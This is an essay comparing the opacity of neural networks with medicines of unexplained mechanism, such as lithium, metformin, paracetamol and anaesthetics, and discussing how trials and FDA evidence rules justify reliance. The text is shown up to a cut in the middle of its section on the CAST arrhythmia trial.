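# Is AI that no one can fully trace different in kind from medicines that no one can fully explain?

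## What does it mean not to know how something works?

A thing is opaque when some person, or everyone, cannot follow how it works. People now use the word mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), but doctors have dealt with opacity for much longer, because they prescribe medicines whose mechanism of action (the chain of biological events by which a medicine produces its effect) nobody has worked out. People disagree about whether the two kinds of ignorance are alike. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine already relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons, so relying on an accurate but unexplained AI system is nothing new. Others think AI is different, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has called the ignorance of how AI works unprecedented in the history of technology.

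"Not knowing how it works" covers several different conditions, some of which have no bearing on the argument, but both sides talk about it as if it were one.

### Opaque to the user, opaque to everyone

Most drivers cannot explain how a gearbox works, and hardly anyone who makes a phone call can explain how the network carries it. Relying on these things is still reasonable, partly because other people understand them. When a gearbox fails, a mechanic can find the worn part and explain why it wore, and the driver could learn the same things from a manual.

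Psychiatrists have used lithium for three-quarters of a century to treat bipolar disorder, an illness of alternating mania and depression. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reports that researchers still have not fully explained how it helps. A patient who wants a full explanation cannot get one, even from a specialist.

Opacity is a relation between a thing and a person, so a claim about it is incomplete until it specifies who doesn't understand what. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) uses this idea to distinguish three degrees of opacity. "Shallow" opacity affects only users, as when a bank tells a customer that its system has refused them a credit card, and the bank could find out why. "Standard" opacity affects experts too, and opacity is "deep" when no expert could remove it even with the best efforts. These degrees correspond fairly well to three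 sources of opacity that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Secrecy and illiteracy prevent only some people from understanding a system, while complexity can prevent everyone from understanding it.

The comparison with medicines concerns only what nobody understands. A phone's engineers know how it works, so "I don't know how my phone works either" is a weak answer to worries about AI, though a common one. People also complain, often with good reason, that a company won't disclose how its system works, but the company could fix that by publishing what it knows. Publishing wouldn't solve the problem with lithium, because nobody has a full explanation of how it works.

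Real systems tend to mix the two. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that estimates a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Clinicians with no programming experience built it using a Google service that chose the network's design automatically. The clinicians did not know the design, though presumably someone at Google could have looked it up. But neither the clinicians nor Google could say which features of a man's retina lead the network to classify it as male. This network and lithium are the running examples from here on.

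### General explanation and case explanation

We can lack a general explanation of how lithium works across patients, a case explanation of why it worked for one patient and not another, or both.

Researchers know many things that lithium does in the body, but nobody has explained which of these effects steady a person's mood, or how. Sakrajda and Rybakowski describe its effects on the movement of salts across cell membranes, on several chains of chemical signals inside cells, on the immune system, on daily rhythms, and on mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy.

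We also lack a case explanation of why lithium helps some patients and not others. *Response and Adverse Effects to Lithium Treatment in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, a study of 262 patients at a hospital in Addis Ababa, counted 27.5% as good responders; earlier studies with the same cut-off found 30% and 33%. Doctors have no reliable way to identify these patients beforehand and often spend months on trial and error. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* describes a genetic study of 2,563 patients from 22 sites that found a single location in the genome linked to response, which probably accounts for little of the variation. Predicting a response is different from explaining it afterwards, but doctors can't reliably do either here because nobody has identified what responders have that other patients lack.

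Korot and colleagues trained the retinal network on about 174,000 photographs, and it scored 0.93 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, each chosen at random, the network ranks the pair correctly about 93 times in 100. Retina specialists cannot readily tell a man's retina from a woman's. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a later study that got similar predictions from diseased eyes, cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance.

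A general explanation would identify which features of a retina drive the network's answers across photographs. Korot and colleagues have begun to find them. On photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the network was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea (the small central area of sharpest vision) but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one, so the fovea probably matters. A separate method, which marks the regions of an image that most affect the output, pointed to the optic nerve and the main blood vessels as well. These results suggest where the information lies, but nobody could say what it is. A case explanation would also have to show why the network classified this photograph, of this person's left eye, as "male".

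The same distinction appears in the technical literature under other names. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) separates the problem of explaining a model as a whole from that of explaining individual outcomes, such as why a system classed one skin lesion as malignant and another as benign.

Knowing how something works in general does not guarantee an explanation of a particular case. Doctors know a great deal about how smoking causes lung cancer, but they often cannot say whether it caused a particular smoker's tumour. A doctor can also explain a case without knowing the mechanism. If a patient's hands shake on lithium, stop shaking when the doctor withdraws it and shake again when the doctor restores it, the doctor has good grounds for blaming the lithium, although this is only a limited explanation of the case.

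### What training produces

With the right access, the makers of the retinal network could print out everything inside it, but the printout would not help them understand how it works. Seeing why requires a rough idea of what a neural network is and where its contents come from.

A photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, one or more for each dot in the image. The network consists of many small units, which researchers call neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function σ:

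output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b)

The result goes to neurons in the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, here a number between 0 (female) and 1 (male). The weights, the w's in the formula, determine what the network computes from any photograph. With different weights, the same arrangement of neurons could sort cats from dogs.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The developers fix the arrangement of neurons and start with weights that are in practice mostly random, so the first answers are worthless. They also pick a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong an answer is. A common one is the squared difference (y − f(x))², where y is the correct label and f(x) is the network's output. If the photograph shows a man's eye (y = 1) and the network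 outputs 0.3, the loss is 0.49.

An algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, and it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this over many batches of photographs. Finally, the developers test the network on photographs they held back from training. If it does badly, they change the settings and train again.

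The training procedure is not mysterious. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. But nobody writes down a rule about foveas or blood vessels at any stage. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same point about the company's own products. Its researchers design the rules of training, but not the particular behaviours that come out of it.

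Training a neural network produces a list of weights. With enough time, anyone could use these weights to calculate by hand the network's exact answer for a given photograph. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) therefore calls such networks fully transparent as mathematics, but argues that the mathematics cannot in general be translated into terms a person understands.

In a simple formula, a weight can have a plain meaning. If an estate agent predicts the price of a flat as 50,000 plus 2,000 for every square metre, the weight 2,000 is what one more square metre adds to the price. A weight of 0.37 between two neurons deep inside the retinal network has no meaning of that sort. Its effect on the answer depends on what the first neuron responds to, which depends on thousands of earlier weights, and on what later neurons do with the result. According to OpenAI, most neurons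 also seem to do many distinct jobs, so a researcher cannot simply go through the network and label them.

The weights of a black-box AI system, together with the arrangement of its neurons, are the mapping from inputs to outputs, so an ideal reasoner who had them could calculate the output. People still lack a description of that calculation that is short enough to grasp and still true. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, also use a simple statistical formula as their contrast, but they overstate the difference when they claim that information about the mapping is unavailable and that even an ideal reasoner could not infer the output. Their claim is right only for people without access to the weights, such as a patient or doctor.

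Such descriptions are possible for small things. OpenAI's researchers trained language models in which almost all the weights were zero, then studied how one of them closes a quotation in computer code with the right mark, single or double. They isolated a handful of connections that detect the opening mark, identify its type, and copy that type to the end. These connections still did the job after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed without them. The researchers therefore know how the model does this, but it is one tiny skill in a model far smaller than the leading ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the technical paper on the method, acknowledges that nobody has yet kept such models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

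### Training opacity and inference opacity

Someone looking at the retinal network's weights might not understand how they got there, or what they do. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, treats these as separate conditions. A network has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how the training data produced its weights, and inference opacity when they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output.

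Hatherley and colleagues, who apply Søgaard's distinction to medicine, say that training opacity arises because learning algorithms are sensitive to small changes in the training data. Even changing the order of the data can lead to different weights. They say that inference opacity arises from size, since a model with millions of weights has far more than anyone can hold in mind.

Not knowing how a system works and not knowing how it came to be that way have different causes, so either can occur without the other. Anyone can follow how a toy network with only two weights gets from input to output, but if nobody recorded the order of the training examples, nobody can say how the weights came to have their exact values. In a junk-mail filter that stores how often each of a million words occurs in junk mail, the origin of every number is clear because it comes straight from a count. But the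 filter's verdict on a long message is the sum of hundreds of small contributions, too many for any reader to survey.

A full record of training is not enough to explain how a network works either. Stein and Raidl use a wider term, learning opacity, for the failure to understand how weights develop during training, and they stress that even the designers, who have complete access to the process, lack this understanding. They compare training to natural systems in which slight initial differences grow into large ones, as when a touch decides which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down. Because random starting weights can affect the result, Korot and colleagues trained their network a second time to identical specifications and got the same score, 0.93. The matching score is reassuring about performance, but it does not establish that the two networks use the same features of the eye.

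Inference opacity matters more than training opacity for the comparison with medicines. It covers both missing explanations, the general one and the one for a particular case, and both have counterparts in lithium. Training opacity has no obvious counterpart, because lithium is a chemical element and its properties don't come from data. This is a real difference between a medicine and an AI system, but it isn't enough to settle whether they differ in kind.

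### What would count as a difference in kind

Lithium is a metal that acts on a body, and the retinal network is arithmetic applied to a photograph. Contrasts like these could be called differences in kind or dismissed as differences of degree, so the distinction needs a test. Because the argument is about whether people may rely on something they cannot explain, the test should be based on what reliance requires. A difference is one of kind if it changes what sort of evidence or explanation people need before they rely on a thing, and one of degree if it changes only how much of it they need.

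Opinion polls illustrate a difference of degree. To detect a two-point lead, a pollster has to question roughly twenty-five times as many voters as for a ten-point lead, because the necessary sample grows with the inverse square of the lead. The larger poll may be unaffordable, but it involves the same kind of work.

Two questions about a football crowd illustrate a difference in kind. Suppose a stadium sold 100 tickets, a gate broke, and 1,000 people are in the seats. If the owner wants to know how much money he lost, he can count heads, and a more careful count will give him a better estimate. But if the police want to prosecute the man in seat 412 for getting in without paying, the count only makes his guilt 90% likely, and most people would still think it wrong to convict him on that figure. No improvement in the count would help, because the court needs evidence about him, such as a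 witness or footage of him at the gate.

This test for a difference in kind is stricter than ordinary usage. Müller observes that a gradual increase can carry a thing over a threshold, as when one more load brings down a bridge. But an engineer makes the same calculation on both sides of the threshold, so by this test nothing has changed in kind. Size in a neural network is a harder case. A person can check a network with ten weights by reading them. With a billion weights, reading is hopeless, and anyone who wants to rely on the network needs other evidence, such as its record on past cases. The increase in size has changed the sort of evidence people can get, so saying that the larger network is only bigger is not enough to show that it is the same in kind.

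This doesn't show that AI differs in kind from medicines, because the human body is also too complicated to check by inspection, and doctors have long relied on records of past cases instead. If the kind of trial that justifies lithium could also justify a hospital's use of an opaque system, only with more patients or more frequent testing, the difference would be one of degree. But a person whom the system turns down for a transplant may be owed a reason specific to them. A trial of any size would fail to provide that reason, just as the head count fails to prove the case against the man in seat 412. Even then, this would be a difference between AI and medicine only if someone could show that a patient who takes lithium and doesn't improve isn't owed such a reason too.

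## How much is unknown about medicines in common use?

People who compare AI systems with medicines tend to cite the same few drugs: aspirin, lithium, paracetamol, general anaesthetics, the wakefulness drug modafinil and the diabetes drug metformin. Doctors used all of them before anyone could explain them, but some of these examples are now out of date. Biochemists understand aspirin very well, and they know modafinil's main action. Nobody can fully explain how lithium steadies mood or how anaesthetics remove consciousness.

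Researchers may know some steps in a drug's mechanism of action but not others. The drug binds to a molecule in the body, called its target. The binding changes what cells and organs do, and these changes make the patient better.

### Aspirin

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made pure acetylsalicylic acid in 1897, and Bayer began selling it as aspirin two years later. The main discovery about how it works came long before 1995, the date given in one popular version of the story, though something important did happen that year.

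In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane ground up guinea-pig lungs and measured how much prostaglandin they produced. Prostaglandins are substances that make nerve endings more sensitive to pain and contribute to fever and swelling. Aspirin reduced the output, and more aspirin reduced it further. This explained why one drug relieves pain, fever and inflammation, and why it can also damage the stomach, since prostaglandins protect the stomach's lining.

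Vane had found what aspirin prevents, but not how it does so. In 1975 Gerald Roth, Philip Majerus and a colleague in St Louis made aspirin with a radioactive tag on one part of the molecule, the acetyl group. The tagged group attached to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, now known as cyclooxygenase or COX. In 1995 Patrick Loll, Daniel Picot and Michael Garavito published the three-dimensional structure of the enzyme disabled by a close chemical relative of aspirin. The acetyl group sits in a narrow channel and blocks the enzyme's raw material.

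The popular date presumably refers to this last result. Anyone who uses it is treating aspirin as unexplained until the positions of individual atoms were known. By a more ordinary standard, doctors gave aspirin for about seventy years before they learned how it worked, and have now known for more than fifty years.

The chemistry also explains a use that Hoffmann never considered. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, need COX to make a substance that causes them to clump. They have no nucleus, so they can't replace an enzyme that aspirin has disabled, and each affected platelet stays impaired for the rest of its life, which lasts about ten days in total. A small daily dose is therefore enough to make clots less likely, which is why doctors give it to people who have had a heart attack.

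Researchers are still finding new effects of aspirin. In 2025 a team led by Rahul Roychoudhuri at Cambridge reported that, at least in mice, the clumping substance also suppresses the immune cells that attack spreading tumours, and that aspirin prevents this. If a woman takes aspirin for ten years and has no second heart attack, her doctor still cannot tell whether the aspirin prevented one or she would have been fine without it.

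Aspirin therefore supports the comparison with AI only as a historical example, because people relied on it for decades before anyone could explain how it works.

### Modafinil and the wording of labels

Chemists at the French company Lafon developed modafinil in the 1970s. It went on sale in France in the early 1990s, and the United States approved it in 1998 for narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day. The American label for the brand Provigil, which MedPath reproduces, has this sentence under "Mechanism of Action": "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown."

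Scientists know quite a lot about how modafinil works, although its label describes the mechanism as unknown. Nerve cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps keep the brain awake, and a protein called the dopamine transporter pumps it back into the cells. Modafinil blocks this pump, so the dopamine stays active for longer. In 2001 researchers gave modafinil to mice bred without the transporter, and it did not keep them awake. In 2009 Nora Volkow and her colleagues scanned the brains of ten healthy men and found that ordinary doses block the transporter in people too. The label even describes the mouse result a few lines after the sentence about the unknown mechanism.

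The main puzzle is why modafinil acts so differently from other drugs that block the dopamine transporter. Cocaine, for example, is much more likely to cause euphoria or addiction. Modafinil may bind to the transporter in a different way. It also affects other chemical messengers involved in waking, and researchers disagree about how much these contribute to its effects.

The label may be blunt partly because of the rules. Section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires companies to summarise what they know about a drug's established mechanism at various levels, from the receptor to the whole body. If the mechanism is not known, the label "must contain a statement about the lack of information". In its guidance for companies, *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration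 (FDA), which regulates medicines, warns against speculative claims about untested mechanisms because they may mislead doctors. It does allow animal findings that are clearly relevant to people. Still, a company with good but incomplete evidence may find it safest to write "unknown".

Small changes in wording make this worse. An older version of the label, the *Provigil PI* ("prescribing information"), states that the "precise" mechanism is unknown. The newer version leaves out "precise".

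Lithium labels vary in much the same way. The FDA-published label for Lithobid, a slow-release brand, says that lithium alters the movement of sodium in nerve and muscle cells and the way nerve cells break down certain messengers, but that the "specific biochemical mechanism" in mania is unknown. This label is still in the old format, for which the current regulations in the eCFR require a concise factual summary of what the drug does in people. In a newer-format lithium label reproduced by DrugCentral, the mechanism section is a single sentence stating that lithium's mechanism as a mood stabiliser is unknown.

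Scientists have a well-supported main target for modafinil, but for lithium they have a list of candidates. Someone who read only the newer labels would conclude that scientists are equally ignorant about both drugs.

### General anaesthetics

The American dentist William Morton gave a patient ether in front of surgeons in Boston in 1846, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it too. For most of the next 150 years, scientists pursued mistaken ideas about how it worked.

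Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a doctor needs to make a patient unconscious. Nerve cells have fatty membranes, so this suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the membrane and disturbing it. The theory seemed to explain why substances as different as ether, chloroform and the inert gas xenon all have the same effect.

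In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb undermined the theory that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. They tested anaesthetics on the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. The drugs dimmed the glow at roughly the concentrations that put animals to sleep, although there was no fat in the test tube, so they must have been acting on the protein directly. Another explanation for why anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in olive oil tend to be more potent is that they bind to oily pockets inside proteins.

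Researchers have since identified several of these proteins. Propofol, which anaesthetists inject to make most patients unconscious, strengthens the action of the GABA-A receptor, a channel that makes nerve cells less likely to fire. In 2003 a team in Zurich tested propofol on mice with a single amino acid changed in this receptor. Doses that normally stop a mouse from pulling back a pinched paw did not stop these mice, which is about the strongest evidence one can get for a drug's target.

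But anaesthetics do not all act on the same target. Ketamine and xenon have little effect on the GABA-A receptor and instead block a channel that normally excites nerve cells. The gases that keep patients unconscious during long operations act on several channels.

A much larger gap is that nobody has established how quieter nerve cells lead to the loss of consciousness, partly because there is no agreed account of how the brain produces consciousness. In 2024, a team led by Earl Miller and Ila Fiete at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that as propofol took effect in monkeys, their brain activity took longer and longer to settle after a disturbance, until the animals lost consciousness. Other groups emphasise the breakdown of communication between distant parts of the brain, or the circuits that control ordinary sleep. These accounts may turn out to be compatible, but they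 describe changes that accompany unconsciousness, and it isn't clear which of the changes causes it.

Anaesthetists can nevertheless explain many individual cases. A national audit in the UK estimated in 2014 that patients report having been awake in about one of every 19,000 general anaesthetics. Often someone can find out why. The dose may have been too small, or a tube may have come loose so that the drug never reached the patient. Finding these causes doesn't require knowing how propofol removes consciousness.

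### Metformin and paracetamol

Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, in which the level of glucose in the blood is too high. The French doctor Jean Sterne reported his first results with it in diabetic patients in 1957, and the United States approved it in 1994. Researchers have proposed many explanations for how it works, but the review *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that its mechanism remains unclear.

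Doctors have a fair idea of what metformin does to the body as a whole. The liver makes glucose and releases it into the blood, and in people with diabetes it makes too much. Metformin reduces this output and makes the gut take up and use more glucose.

The molecular explanation of how metformin works keeps changing. In 2000 two groups found that the drug slows complex I, an enzyme that mitochondria use to produce energy. A year later another group found that metformin switches on AMPK, a protein that detects when a cell is short of energy. For some time this seemed to explain the drug's effect. Slowing complex I would leave liver cells short of energy, AMPK would detect the shortage, and the liver would stop using energy to make glucose. But in 2010 French researchers found that metformin still lowered blood glucose in mice bred without AMPK in their livers. Critics also pointed out that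 many experiments had used far more of the drug than reaches a patient's cells.

More recent experiments have not ended the argument. In 2024, Navdeep Chandel and his colleagues at Northwestern University reported giving mice a yeast enzyme that can stand in for complex I but is unaffected by metformin. Metformin lowered these animals' glucose less than it normally does, which is good evidence that complex I matters after all. In 2025, a group led by Makoto Fukuda at Baylor College of Medicine reported that low doses of metformin depend on the brain to work. When the group removed the protein Rap1 from one small region of mice's brains, low doses stopped working, but other diabetes drugs still worked.

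Both results could be correct, since metformin may act in several organs and do different things at different doses. In that case, there may be no single mechanism to find. Researchers still lack an account of how much each mechanism contributes in a person who takes the usual tablets.

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a harder case, because researchers disagree even about the general way it works. Doctors tried it in the late nineteenth century and then neglected it for about fifty years. They returned to it in the 1950s, after Bernard Brodie and Julius Axelrod had shown that an older painkiller works because the body turns it into paracetamol.

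Paracetamol relieves pain and fever like aspirin but does little for inflammation, so Vane's discovery that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins does not fully explain how paracetamol works. Paracetamol does reduce prostaglandins, but only weakly in inflamed tissue. In 2002 researchers proposed that it blocks a special form of the prostaglandin-making enzyme COX in the brain. They had found this form in dogs, but the human version turned out not to work as a COX enzyme.

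Another idea is that paracetamol works through a substance the body makes from it. In 2005 a Swedish group showed that rats' brains convert some of the drug into AM404. Many researchers concluded that AM404 relieves pain inside the brain and spinal cord, partly by raising the levels of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. But in 2025 Alexander Binshtok's group in Jerusalem reported that AM404 also forms in nerves outside the brain, where it blocks the sodium channels that carry pain signals. The same year, Alex Straiker and his colleagues at Indiana University found that paracetamol lowers one of the cannabis-like chemicals in mice, and they argued that this reduction is what relieves pain.

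These experiments used rodents and isolated cells, so we don't yet know which of the results hold for people with headaches. It's also hard to explain why any one headache went away after treatment, since most go away by themselves.

The claim that nobody knows how paracetamol works is true of its pain relief, but scientists understand much better how an overdose kills. The liver converts a small part of each dose into a poison and neutralises it with a substance called glutathione. After a large overdose, the glutathione runs out and the poison destroys liver cells. Researchers worked this out in the 1970s, and it led them to an antidote, acetylcysteine, which the body uses to make more glutathione.

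### Lithium

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported giving lithium to ten patients with mania, several of whom improved dramatically. He had noticed that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, though the lethargy may have been a sign of poisoning. The United States did not approve lithium until 1970, according to *lithium carbonate*, a copy of a current label.

Researchers have focused most on two of lithium's many effects on the body as possible explanations for how it treats bipolar disorder. Lithium resembles magnesium closely enough to replace it in certain enzymes, which makes them less active. One of these enzymes recycles inositol, which cells need to relay some signals. On this theory, lithium calms overactive signalling by reducing the supply of inositol. The other enzyme, GSK-3, regulates many processes in the cell, including growth and the daily clock. Researchers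 have evidence for each theory, mostly from cells and animals, but they have no good animal model of bipolar disorder with which to settle the question, since nobody can tell whether an overactive mouse has mania.

The most suggestive work on individual patients comes from Fred Gage's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In 2015 his team took skin cells from a handful of people with bipolar disorder and turned them into nerve cells, which fired too readily. Lithium calmed the cells of patients who had done well on the drug, but not the cells of those who hadn't. If larger studies bear this out, the difference between the two groups is present in their individual cells, though the experiment doesn't identify what it is.

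Doctors know more about how to use lithium safely than about how it works. Its label warns that poisoning can occur at blood levels close to the ones that help, so patients need regular blood tests. These tests can sometimes partly explain a patient's relapse too. If her lithium level has fallen, perhaps because she stopped taking the tablets, her doctor has a good idea of why she relapsed, but if the level is normal, he usually doesn't.

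### How many medicines have no known mechanism?

These drugs are famous partly because they are puzzling, so they can't show how common the problem is. The figures people usually quote come from two reviews. In 2000 Jürgen Drews reported that 7% of approved drugs had no defined molecular target. In 2006 John Overington and his colleagues could not find a protein target for about 18% of FDA-approved drugs.

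In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) looked for the missing targets of approved drugs. They began with 1,382 approved drugs from DrugBank, a public database that listed no primary target for 127 of them. They excluded 44 whose missing target wasn't really a mystery, such as creams, diagnostic agents and drugs that work without acting on a protein, and five more with very large molecules. This left 78 drugs, or 5.6% of the 1,382.

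To find targets for these drugs, the team used a computer program that looks for chemical similarities. Chemists know many substances that bind to each of some 2,500 targets. For each target, the program compares a drug with all the substances known to bind to it and adds up the similarities. It then estimates how many matches at least as good would turn up by chance. The smaller that number, the more likely the drug is to bind to the target too. For most of the 78 drugs, the program found at least one match for which the number was below 0.00001. The researchers kept the targets that made sense for the illness in question and searched the scientific literature for experiments that would confirm them.

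The team was surprised by how often someone had already published the answer. They confirmed the program's suggestion for 19 drugs in the literature and found sensible targets for another 31 by searching by hand. With the help of a new edition of DrugBank, they reduced the number of approved drugs without a known target to 13, less than 1%. In a second list, of 1,431 drugs approved anywhere in the world, the number fell from 352, or 25%, to about 40 (the paper gives both 41 and 44). Much of the apparent ignorance came from incomplete databases, which lacked targets that specialists already knew.

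In laboratory tests, the team also found targets for seven drugs that did seem to lack them. One was nefopam, a widely used painkiller. At concentrations that occur in patients' blood, it bound strongly to the proteins that clear away serotonin and noradrenaline, two of the brain's chemical messengers. Some antidepressants that also relieve pain act on the same proteins.

The count may be too optimistic, however. Pharmacologists believed they knew the targets of benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, and DrugBank listed them. When Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested the drug, it had almost no effect on those targets, and they found no published experiment showing that it did. It bound to other receptors instead. Counting only the drugs with no listed target misses errors like this, and nobody knows how many there are.

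Researchers have since identified a few more drug targets. *Identification and Validation of Carbonic Anhydrase II as the First Target*, for example, reports one for the anti-inflammatory drug actarit. But the 2012 count is not easy to repeat from a database alone. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* explains that when a drug has no clear molecular target, the curators of ChEMBL, another large database, write a short summary in the mechanism field, such as "Unknown" or "Laxative". Counting all such drugs as unexplained would include some whose action is understood.

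Companies can still sell new drugs without explaining how they work, because the FDA requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective but not an account of how it works. At least half of the drugs in use date from a time when scientists tested substances on whole tissues and had to guess at the targets. But Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of drugs that are the first of their type still come from tests that look for a useful effect in cells or animals rather than binding to a chosen target.

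The more serious limitation is that identifying a drug's target only begins to explain how the drug works. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues describe the targets they found only as reasonable candidates. A drug may also act through several targets, so finding one can leave others undiscovered.

By their count, fewer than one approved drug in a hundred is completely unexplained, but many more must lack a full explanation, and nobody has a good figure for how many. The team could find no target for metformin, among other drugs, whereas propofol has a well-established target, the GABA-A receptor. By this kind of count, propofol is therefore the better understood of the two. Yet doctors know roughly how metformin lowers blood glucose (it makes the liver release less), while nobody has even a rough account of how propofol makes a patient unconscious that most researchers would accept.

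## What justifies taking a medicine that nobody can explain?

Doctors have good evidence that lithium works, though they can't fully explain how. Such evidence comes mainly from randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. A trial can show that a drug works without giving any clue to how. But trials miss some harms, and knowing the mechanism sometimes helps doctors find them.

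### How a trial can do without a mechanism

Suppose a psychiatrist gives lithium to 100 patients who have recovered from mania, and 60 of them stay well for a year. She has learned very little about whether lithium works. Some of the patients would have stayed well anyway, some may have done better because they expected to, and a hopeful doctor can easily overlook a mild relapse.

She therefore recruits 200 patients and draws lots to decide which half get lithium and which half get a placebo, an inert tablet that looks the same. Neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who is taking which, so hopes and expectations should affect both groups equally. Because she drew lots, the groups will differ a little, but only by luck, in age, genes, the severity of the illness and even factors that nobody has thought of. Matching the groups by hand could have balanced only the factors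 she knew about.

After a year, 60 patients on lithium are still well, compared with 40 on the placebo. If lithium does nothing, 100 of the patients were going to stay well whichever tablet they took, and the random draw happened to put 60 of them in the lithium group. A draw would favour lithium by at least this much only about 4 times in 1,000, so either lithium helped or something quite unlikely happened. This reasoning doesn't depend on knowing what lithium does to cells or enzymes, and it would work equally well for a herb or an operation.

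The argument depends on how well the researchers run the trial. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the agency's draft advice to companies, gives examples of randomised trials that may not count. In one, many patients drop out. In another, a drug's effects reveal who is taking it, and the researchers measure how far patients walk in six minutes, which depends partly on how hard they try. Lithium often makes people's hands shake, so a trial of lithium could have the same problem.

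Even a perfect trial would not show why a particular patient stayed well. About 40 of the 60 patients who stayed well on lithium would presumably have stayed well on the placebo too, but the psychiatrist can't tell which ones.

### What the law asks for

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. They must provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, with results from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. This definition does not require anyone to know how the drug works. The FDA must also find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

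Knowing the mechanism can still affect how much evidence the FDA wants. For decades it usually expected two successful trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior officials at the agency, explain that the second trial was a safeguard against luck, since a useless drug has about 250 chances in 10,000 of passing one trial by luck but only about 6 in 10,000 of passing two. They announced that one trial plus other supporting evidence would normally be enough from then on. They argued that scientists now understand the biology of drugs well enough for that knowledge to provide some of the assurance that used to come from the second trial.

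The FDA's draft, which would put this policy into practice, warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too weak when nobody understands the disease or the drug's mechanism well. This is because the risk of a wrong conclusion depends on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. Let π be the share of tested drugs that really work, α the chance that a useless drug passes, and P the chance that a working drug passes. Then

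share of passes that are false = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + Pπ]

Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial and a drug that works has a 90% chance. If half the drugs tested work, about 3% of those that pass are useless. If only one in ten works, 20% of those that pass are useless. Someone with good reason to expect a drug to work can therefore trust a single successful trial more than someone who is guessing.

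Prasad and Makary say that the FDA may still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific", a description that fits lithium fairly well. A missing mechanism can therefore lead the FDA to ask for more or stricter trials, but this is only a difference of degree, because the evidence it asks for still comes from trials.

Treatments designed for a handful of patients with a rare genetic illness are an exception, because there are too few patients for a randomised trial. In February 2026 the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for them. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), the company must identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and develop a treatment that acts directly on it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial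 Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier version, in which the FDA also looked for evidence that the treatment had reached its target and that patients had improved. Under this approach, knowledge of the mechanism replaces much of the evidence that a trial would normally provide. A drug like lithium could not qualify, because nobody knows what causes bipolar disorder.

### Mechanisms that misled

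Prasad and Makary's best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and national statistics later showed a large fall in deaths. But doctors have trusted other mechanisms that seemed convincing and turned out to be wrong, or at least incomplete.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the trial that tested this idea, usually called CAST.

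The researchers admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs did suppress, so the drugs had already done what doctors expected of them. The patients then received either a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, Journal Watch (1991) reported, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos. This is 8.3% against 3.5%. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) breaks the deaths down by cause:

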